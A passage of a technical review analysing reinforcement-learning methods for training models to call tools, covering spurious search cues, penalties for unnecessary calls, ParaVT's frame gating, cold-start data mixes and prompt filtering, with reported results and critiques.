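The experimenters then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue. Any difference in searching must come from the cue, because the problems are otherwise identical. The search rates, in percent, were:

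| Cue in training | Competition-style problems, with cue | Without cue | School-level problems, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Reference label | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Answer tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

Before training, the same cues changed the search rate by less than half a point, so the model learned to respond to them during reinforcement learning.

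An accuracy test could easily miss these unnecessary searches. With the web-index cue, the search rate on school-level problems rose by 39 points, but accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. The model often searched when it didn't need to and still got the answer right, so the reward did little to discourage searching.

Adding programming-related cues to the mathematics problems did not have a similar effect. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but barely changed on mathematics. The paper suggests that a cue becomes linked to a tool only after the model has learned to use that tool successfully. Training can't reinforce the link if using the tool rarely leads to extra reward.

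The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. With only two tasks and one training run per cue, the evidence that competence plays a role is suggestive at best.

#### The 80 percent threshold

The experimenters also varied how often the answer-tags cue appeared with questions suited to search. On competition-style problems, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when all the prompts with the cue were factual, 12.1 points when 90 percent were, and 11.7 points when 80 percent were. The effect was zero at 70 percent, 1.4 points at 60 percent, and 2.1 points at 50 percent.

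This looks like a threshold between 70 and 80 percent. But the experiment used one cue, one seed and 30 training steps, so the threshold could well differ with longer training or other cues. The risk is plausible in ordinary training data too. If most questions that need a tool come from one dataset with a distinctive template, the model may learn to respond to the template.

### Penalising unnecessary calls

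To remove the false triggers, the *Spurious Tool Use* experimenters asked another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge every call. The reward became

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - 0.5\,u$$

where u is the number of calls judged unnecessary. A necessary call earns no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward by making extra calls. With this penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent, with or without the cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

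These results show that the penalty stopped needless searches, but not that it preserved useful ones. *Spurious Tool Use* reports the penalty's effect only on mathematics problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero. A model that never searched would do just as well on this measure. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the model still searched when it should.

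The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the tool's input. Following its instructions, it decides whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool, and classifies simple arithmetic and double-checking as unnecessary. But whether a tool is necessary depends on the model being trained, so this judge could penalise a 7-billion-parameter model for calls that it needs but a stronger model doesn't.

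Mistakes by the judge can cancel the benefit of a useful tool call. If a call raises accuracy by 20 points, it adds 0.2 to the expected reward. With a penalty of 0.5, the call lowers the expected reward overall if the judge wrongly rejects it more than 40 percent of the time. If the call adds only 5 points, that threshold falls to 10 percent. The penalty could therefore make a model that already calls its tools too rarely skip them even more often. GPT-5 Nano also graded the final answers, so the whole reward depended on one model's judgement.

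A developer could instead measure how much the tool helps on each question before training, then scale the reward by that estimate, as Yang and colleagues' AdaTooler-V system does. But the estimate can become outdated. In the crop-and-zoom experiments, for example, the tool's benefit to Qwen3-VL shrank during training, so a bonus based on the initial benefit would have ended up too large.

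## Building prompts and training data that make tools matter

A developer can change the training questions so that answers given without the tool are more often wrong, instead of rewarding tool calls directly. A reward for correct answers then favours calling the tool, and pointless calls get no extra reward. The cold-start examples also determine how well the model uses its tool when reinforcement learning begins.

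### Showing the model fewer frames

Yang and colleagues changed the questions by limiting what the model sees before it decides whether to crop. They call the method nFrames Gating. For each prompt, the software draws the maximum number of overview frames at random:

$$n \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\{4, 8, 16, 32, 64\})$$

All eight rollouts of the prompt start from the same overview. The cropping tool can still supply up to 16 frames from any part of the video.

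In a one-minute clip, a crop adds nothing to a 64-frame overview. With a four-frame overview, the frames are at least 15 seconds apart, so most of what a ten-second crop covers is new. Gating can therefore make the tool useful even on short clips.

The rollouts need to share an overview because GRPO compares them with one another. If one rollout started from 64 frames and another from 4, the first would be more likely to succeed whether or not it called the tool, so some of its advantage would come from the number of frames it happened to get. FrameMind, another video system that Yang and colleagues discuss, does vary the number of frames within a group.

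The call-or-skip inequality shows how gating changes the model's choice. In the earlier example, the tool raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent and broken calls always failed, so calling beat answering directly only when the parse rate exceeded 75 percent. If a sparse overview lowers the accuracy of direct answers to 30 percent, calling is better once the parse rate exceeds 37.5 percent. ParaVT's cold-started model may have written about 47 percent of its calls correctly. At that rate, calling the tool would give a correct answer about 38 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for answering directly from a full overview and 30 percent from a sparse one.

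This example may make gating look better than it is in practice, because the model also uses the overview to decide where to crop, and with only four frames it may choose the wrong part of the video. If accuracy after a working call falls from 80 to 50 percent, the required parse rate rises from 37.5 to 60 percent. Gating works best when the overview contains enough to locate an event but not enough to answer the question.

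Yang and colleagues keep 64 frames as an option so that the model still gets questions it can answer directly. They expect that too few restricted prompts would give a weak signal, and too many would make the model call its tool excessively. The less restricted prompts can also cancel the effect of the others. Suppose direct answers are right 30, 40, 50, 55 and 60 percent of the time at the five frame limits, an average of 47 percent. If calling the tool earns a reward of 0.38 at every limit, it beats answering directly only on prompts with four frames. A model that followed one rule for every prompt would learn to skip the tool. To benefit from gating, it would have to learn to call the tool when it has few frames and answer directly when it has many.

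### Testing gating and anchoring separately

Yang and colleagues trained the cold-started model with only gating, with only Exploration Anchoring (their reward for complete tags), and with both. The last column below is the simple average of the model's six multiple-choice test scores.

| Training | Mean format reward | Tool calls per rollout | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.13 | 0.02 | 59.9 |
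| Anchoring alone | 0.35 | 0.19 | 60.1 |
| Gating alone | 0.10 | 1.36 | 59.4 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.21 | 60.9 |

Gating alone greatly increased tool use without improving the format. This is hard to reconcile with a claim on the ParaVT project page by LMMs-Lab, a research group that includes several of the paper's authors. According to the page, anchoring "must take effect first" so that gating can reward readable tool calls. This makes some sense, because unreadable calls can't help the model answer. But the model evidently didn't need a high format reward to keep calling its tool. In another run, a penalty for skipping the tool also kept the model calling it while the format reward stayed low.

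However, the gating-only model may have written more usable calls than its format reward of 0.10 suggests, because a rollout with a readable call but no complete answer block would lose much of that reward. The parse rate for this run would show how many of its 1.36 calls per rollout were readable.

More calls did not produce better answers. The gating-only model had the lowest average score in the table, and it scored 2.2 points below plain GRPO on MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level video questions. Readable formatting may therefore do more to make calls useful than to make them frequent.

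Adding gating to anchoring raised tool calls only from 0.19 to 0.21 per rollout, a much smaller increase than we would expect if gating makes the tool more valuable. Adding anchoring to gating removed most of the calls, possibly because anchoring makes direct answers safer. A direct answer can earn the credit for closed reasoning, while every tool call adds tags that might break. Each combination was run only once, so chance could also have contributed to this result.

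Without the tool bonus, calls nearly disappeared even though gating was still active, so gating and anchoring together were not enough to maintain much tool use. If the gating-only run included the bonus, the bonus may explain some of that run's 1.36 calls.

Even with the full recipe, only 14.4 percent of training rollouts contained a tool call. Gating limits the overview to 32 frames or fewer on 80 percent of prompts. Even if all the rollouts with calls came from those prompts, the model would have skipped the tool in 82 percent of rollouts on them. In the final tests, the model called the tool on almost every question, even though it had 64 overview frames. The test videos may have been long enough to justify this, but neither result suggests that the model learned to call its tool mainly when frames were scarce. Giving it the same questions with 4 frames and then with 64 would test this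 directly.

Yang and colleagues tried gating only with video cropping. Other tools would need a different way to make direct answers harder, such as larger numbers for a calculator.

### ParaVT's test results in proportion

The ParaVT paper reports an average improvement of 7.9 percent over the original Qwen3-VL. This figure averages the relative increases in seven scores: the six multiple-choice scores and one for locating events in time. On LVBench, a test on very long videos, the score rose from 33.1 to 39.8, an increase of 6.7 points, or 20.2 percent. The average increase across all seven scores is 3.7 points.

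The multiple-choice scores show how much each stage of training contributed:

| Training | LongVideoBench | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Cold start | 58.0 | 59.7 |
| Cold start, then plain GRPO | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| Cold start, then full method | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Full method without a cold start | 58.6 | 60.4 |

The cold start accounts for about 3.1 of the 4.2 points gained by the complete pipeline. The full method adds 1.0 point over plain GRPO, and about half of this comes from LongVideoBench, where the score rose from 57.5 to 60.4, or 39 more correct answers out of 1,337. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the difference would be about 1.5 times its standard error. Both methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but each was trained only once, so some doubt remains. Yang and colleagues say that reinforcement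 learning contributed mainly to stable formatting and tool use in training, not to a large gain in final accuracy.

The last row makes the cold start look less essential. Without it, the full method still produced almost 90 percent of the total gain, so the two stages seem to provide much of the same benefit. This is surprising because earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on the original model failed to produce readable rollouts. The paper doesn't report the new run's format reward or tool-call rate, which would show whether the model learned to use its tool without a cold start or improved mostly in other ways.

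Some of the gain may also come from learning to follow the test prompt. The original Qwen3-VL was tested with ParaVT's prompt for making several tool calls at once, which it had not been trained to follow. A score for the original model answering directly from the same 64 frames would be a useful second baseline.

ParaVT beat the other open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the paper's comparison on six of the seven scores. Requesting several crops at once seems to have helped. When Yang and colleagues made the finished model request one crop at a time, its average multiple-choice score fell from 60.9 to 59.4. The average time per question rose from 48.5 to 80.1 seconds, because the model had to process its growing context again after each crop. This comparison favours requesting several crops at once, since the model had trained that way. Still, the 1.5-point difference is larger than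 the gap between plain GRPO and the full method.

### The mix of examples in the cold start

Yang and colleagues first tried a cold start with 212,000 examples, 14 percent of which used tools. They then switched to the final mix of about 97,000 examples, 30 percent of which used tools. The smaller mix led to stronger tool calling during reinforcement learning, so they concluded that the share of tool-using examples mattered more than the total number of examples.

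The sizes of the two mixes seem to support this. Each contained between 29,000 and 30,000 tool-using examples, and the larger one differed mainly in having far more ordinary questions. But ParaVT's chosen starting copy had trained on only about 16,000 examples from the smaller mix, of which roughly 4,800 would have used tools. The same amount of training on the larger mix would have included only about 2,200. The model may have called its tool more often just because it had more practice. Training on equal numbers of tool-using examples, with different amounts of other material, would separate the two explanations.

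Most of the tool-using examples originally requested one crop per turn. Yang and colleagues merged neighbouring requests into one turn if the time windows did not overlap and neither result referred to the other. They also replaced the returned frames with written summaries, to match what the model would receive during reinforcement learning. Merging changed little because many examples contained only one crop. Only one set of 2,500 examples consistently requested several crops at once, averaging 4.4 per example.

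Adding more examples of this kind did not help, since the resulting model made no tool calls during reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using the cold start to teach the format, without trying to control exactly when the model calls its tool.

Their attempt to recycle the model's own rollouts also failed. They had selected rollouts for correct formatting, which may have favoured those with few tool calls. If a model gets each structural token right 95 percent of the time, 81 percent of direct answers pass a format check, compared with 54 percent of rollouts with four calls. After filtering, an equal mixture of the two would be 60 percent direct answers. Training on rollouts filtered this way can teach the model to skip its tool before reinforcement learning starts.

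### Reasoning before each tool call

Hu and colleagues compared three cold starts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model trained on examples with one call kept using its tools, while the model trained on examples with at least four calls almost stopped. The examples had similar total lengths, so those with more calls had less room to explain each one. Reasoning before a call averaged 623 tokens in the one-call examples, 302 in those with two or three calls, and 161 in those with four or more.

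Hu and colleagues suspected that the short reasoning, and not just the number of calls, had taught the model to use its tools badly. They noticed that rollouts still using tools at the end of reinforcement learning contained more reasoning before the first call. In the model trained on examples with at least four calls, this reasoning grew from 266 to 385 tokens. Training may have favoured well-planned calls, but the questions on which the model still called its tools may also have been harder and needed more reasoning.

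#### Selecting examples with longer reasoning

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues ranked the examples with at least four calls by average reasoning per call. They ranked zooming and coding examples separately and kept the original share of examples without tools. One selection contained 320 of the 2,000 examples and about a quarter of the training tokens. They trained the model on it four times, so the total training text stayed about the same. Average reasoning before a call rose from 161 to 263 tokens.

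They also built several comparison sets, then gave every model the same 32 updates of GRPO with a reward only for correct answers. The final scores cover 6,431 questions from five image benchmarks, with tools available:

| Cold-start examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full set | 66.24% |
| Longest reasoning per call, a quarter of the tokens | 69.75% |
| Random selection, a quarter of the tokens | 66.67% |
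| Random selection with a similar mix, a quarter of the tokens | 68.39% |
| Longest total reasoning, a quarter of the tokens | 65.15% |
| Longest reasoning per call, half of the tokens | 67.92% |
| The previous set with about half of the reasoning before each call removed | 65.85% |

The best selection beat the full set by 3.5 points, but a random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths also beat it by about 2.2 points. The longer reasoning before calls can therefore explain at most about 1.4 points of the gain in this comparison. Total reasoning was a poor guide to which examples were useful, because an example with many calls can contain a lot of reasoning while explaining each call only briefly.

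Shortening the reasoning in otherwise identical examples lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Hu and colleagues removed sentences from the middle of each passage and kept the beginning and the last sentence before the call. This may have made the reasoning less coherent as well as shorter. The model also trained on the shortened examples, including their calls and final answers, four times instead of twice. These differences make it hard to attribute the whole drop to missing reasoning.

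Hu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. Accuracy averaged 69.58 percent with the selected examples and 67.47 percent with the full set, and was higher with the selected examples in all three pairs of runs. The average gap of 2.1 points is smaller than in the original run but about three times its standard error, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that error. The selected examples also gave a 1.7-point advantage on Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer model. The benefit of this selection is fairly well supported, but the repeated runs did not include the random selection with a similar mix, the most important comparison for the claim about reasoning.

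#### Whether the model kept using its tools

Longer reasoning before calls did not preserve frequent tool use in the first 32 updates. A longer run with 64 updates gave the following shares of questions with at least one tool call:

| Cold-start examples | Start | Update 16 | Update 32 | Update 48 | Update 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 59.80% | 6.29% | 2.11% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Longest reasoning per call | 58.48% | 2.89% | 5.20% | 8.79% | 19.10% |

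Tool use fell sharply with both cold starts but later recovered with the selected examples, which fits the idea that the model had learned to make more useful calls. Accuracy after 64 updates was 69.35 percent, slightly below the 69.75 percent in the main 32-update run, so the extra calls brought no visible gain in overall accuracy. One run also isn't enough to tell how reliably tool use recovers.

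Hu and colleagues also tested the models from the main comparison without tools. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 68.90 percent for the model trained on the full set and 68.57 percent for the one trained on the selected examples. Access to tools lowered the full-set model's score by 2.66 points and raised the other model's by 1.18 points. At first sight, almost all of the benefit from the selected examples comes from better tool use.

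The results on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, show that this can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on selected examples called a tool on only 0.6 percent of these questions, yet its score was 1.0 point higher with tools available. Even if every call had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the calls would explain only 0.6 points of the gain. The rest must have come from answers that changed without a call, perhaps because the prompt with tools has different instructions. Comparing the answers question by question would separate this effect from the effect of the calls.

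Hu and colleagues found some direct evidence that the calls themselves improved. They asked GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model, to judge samples of tool use on two mathematics benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the selected examples raised the share of successful code results that the trained model used correctly from 41.9 to 71.3 percent on MathVista, and from 58.5 to 84.2 percent on WeMath. The trained model also chose suitable tools and inputs more often on both benchmarks.

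Training on the selected examples did not consistently improve the model's decisions about whether to call a tool. On MathVista, GPT-6.1-Sol judged the first call justified in 46.9 percent of the sampled rollouts from this model, compared with 62.5 percent for the model trained on the full set, but the order reversed on WeMath. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 32 rollouts, and each model's sample could contain different questions. The selected examples seem to have taught the model more about how to use its tools than about when to use them.

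#### How long an early advantage lasts

Hu and colleagues' idealised equations offer a reason to expect better cold-start examples to have a lasting effect. Under a reward for correct answers, a model's accuracy A on a question changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\,(1-A)$$

The odds of a correct answer, A/(1−A), then grow by the same factor for every model over the same period, so a model that starts with higher accuracy keeps its lead. The same is true of accuracy in rollouts that use tools.

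In the original comparison of three cold starts, the weaker models caught up much more than this predicts. The model trained on one-call examples improved from 59.3 to 67.7 percent with tools available, multiplying its odds of a correct answer by about 1.43. The same factor would have raised the model trained on examples with at least four calls from 43.5 to 52.4 percent, but it reached 66.2. The equation applies to single questions, so it is only approximate for average scores, but the gap suggests that a model can quickly recover from a poor cold start by dropping calls that lower its accuracy.

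In this comparison too, frequent tool use was not a sign of success. The model trained on one-call examples still used its tools on most questions after reinforcement learning, but its accuracy barely changed when Hu and colleagues removed them. The model trained on examples with two or three calls scored 70.56 percent without tools, slightly more than the best model in the selection experiment scored with tools.

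These findings may also matter for ParaVT's merged examples, in which several crops can follow one block of reasoning. If each call needs its own explanation, merging could make the examples less useful. But one good plan may be enough for several independent crops. No one has yet compared the two kinds of explanation in ParaVT.

### Removing prompts that teach nothing

Developers can also save computing power by removing prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward, since identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal. Before training, Yang and colleagues screened out only seven questions on which every trial rollout had failed.

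This probably had almost no effect on the result, because the released model seems to have trained on less than a tenth of the prompts, which would include fewer than one of those seven on average. Yang and colleagues also note that a filter based on the cold-started model can't guarantee a useful signal later, because the model changes during training. *DAPO* avoids this problem by checking the rewards throughout training.

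A prompt that fails screening may still be useful. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all eight independent attempts about 17 percent of the time. Removing every prompt with eight failures would therefore discard some that the model could learn from, including some it failed only because it had not yet used its tool well.

Gating is an alternative to discarding prompts that are too easy. If the model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time from 64 frames, all eight rollouts have the same result in about 66 percent of groups. If fewer frames lower its accuracy to 60 percent, that share falls below 2 percent. But gating can make hard prompts less informative unless the tool makes up for the missing frames. If accuracy drops from 30 to 10 percent, the share of groups with identical results rises from about 6 to 43 percent.

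Even a prompt with varied rewards may teach the model nothing about its tool. If a group has four correct direct answers and four wrong ones, it passes *DAPO*'s filter but contains no tool calls to compare them with. In ParaVT, 14.4 percent of rollouts include a call, so about 29 percent of eight-rollout groups would contain none if calls were independent. Calls probably cluster on certain prompts, which would make the true share higher.

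To select prompts for tool use, a developer would need to compare the model's accuracy with and without the tool. Hong and colleagues came close to this for *DeepEyesV2* by choosing questions that the original model usually failed but could solve with tools. These questions give the model more reason to call tools, but less practice at recognising when it can answer directly. Mixing in questions it can answer without tools would let it learn the difference, provided its tool calls work often enough to earn the reward.
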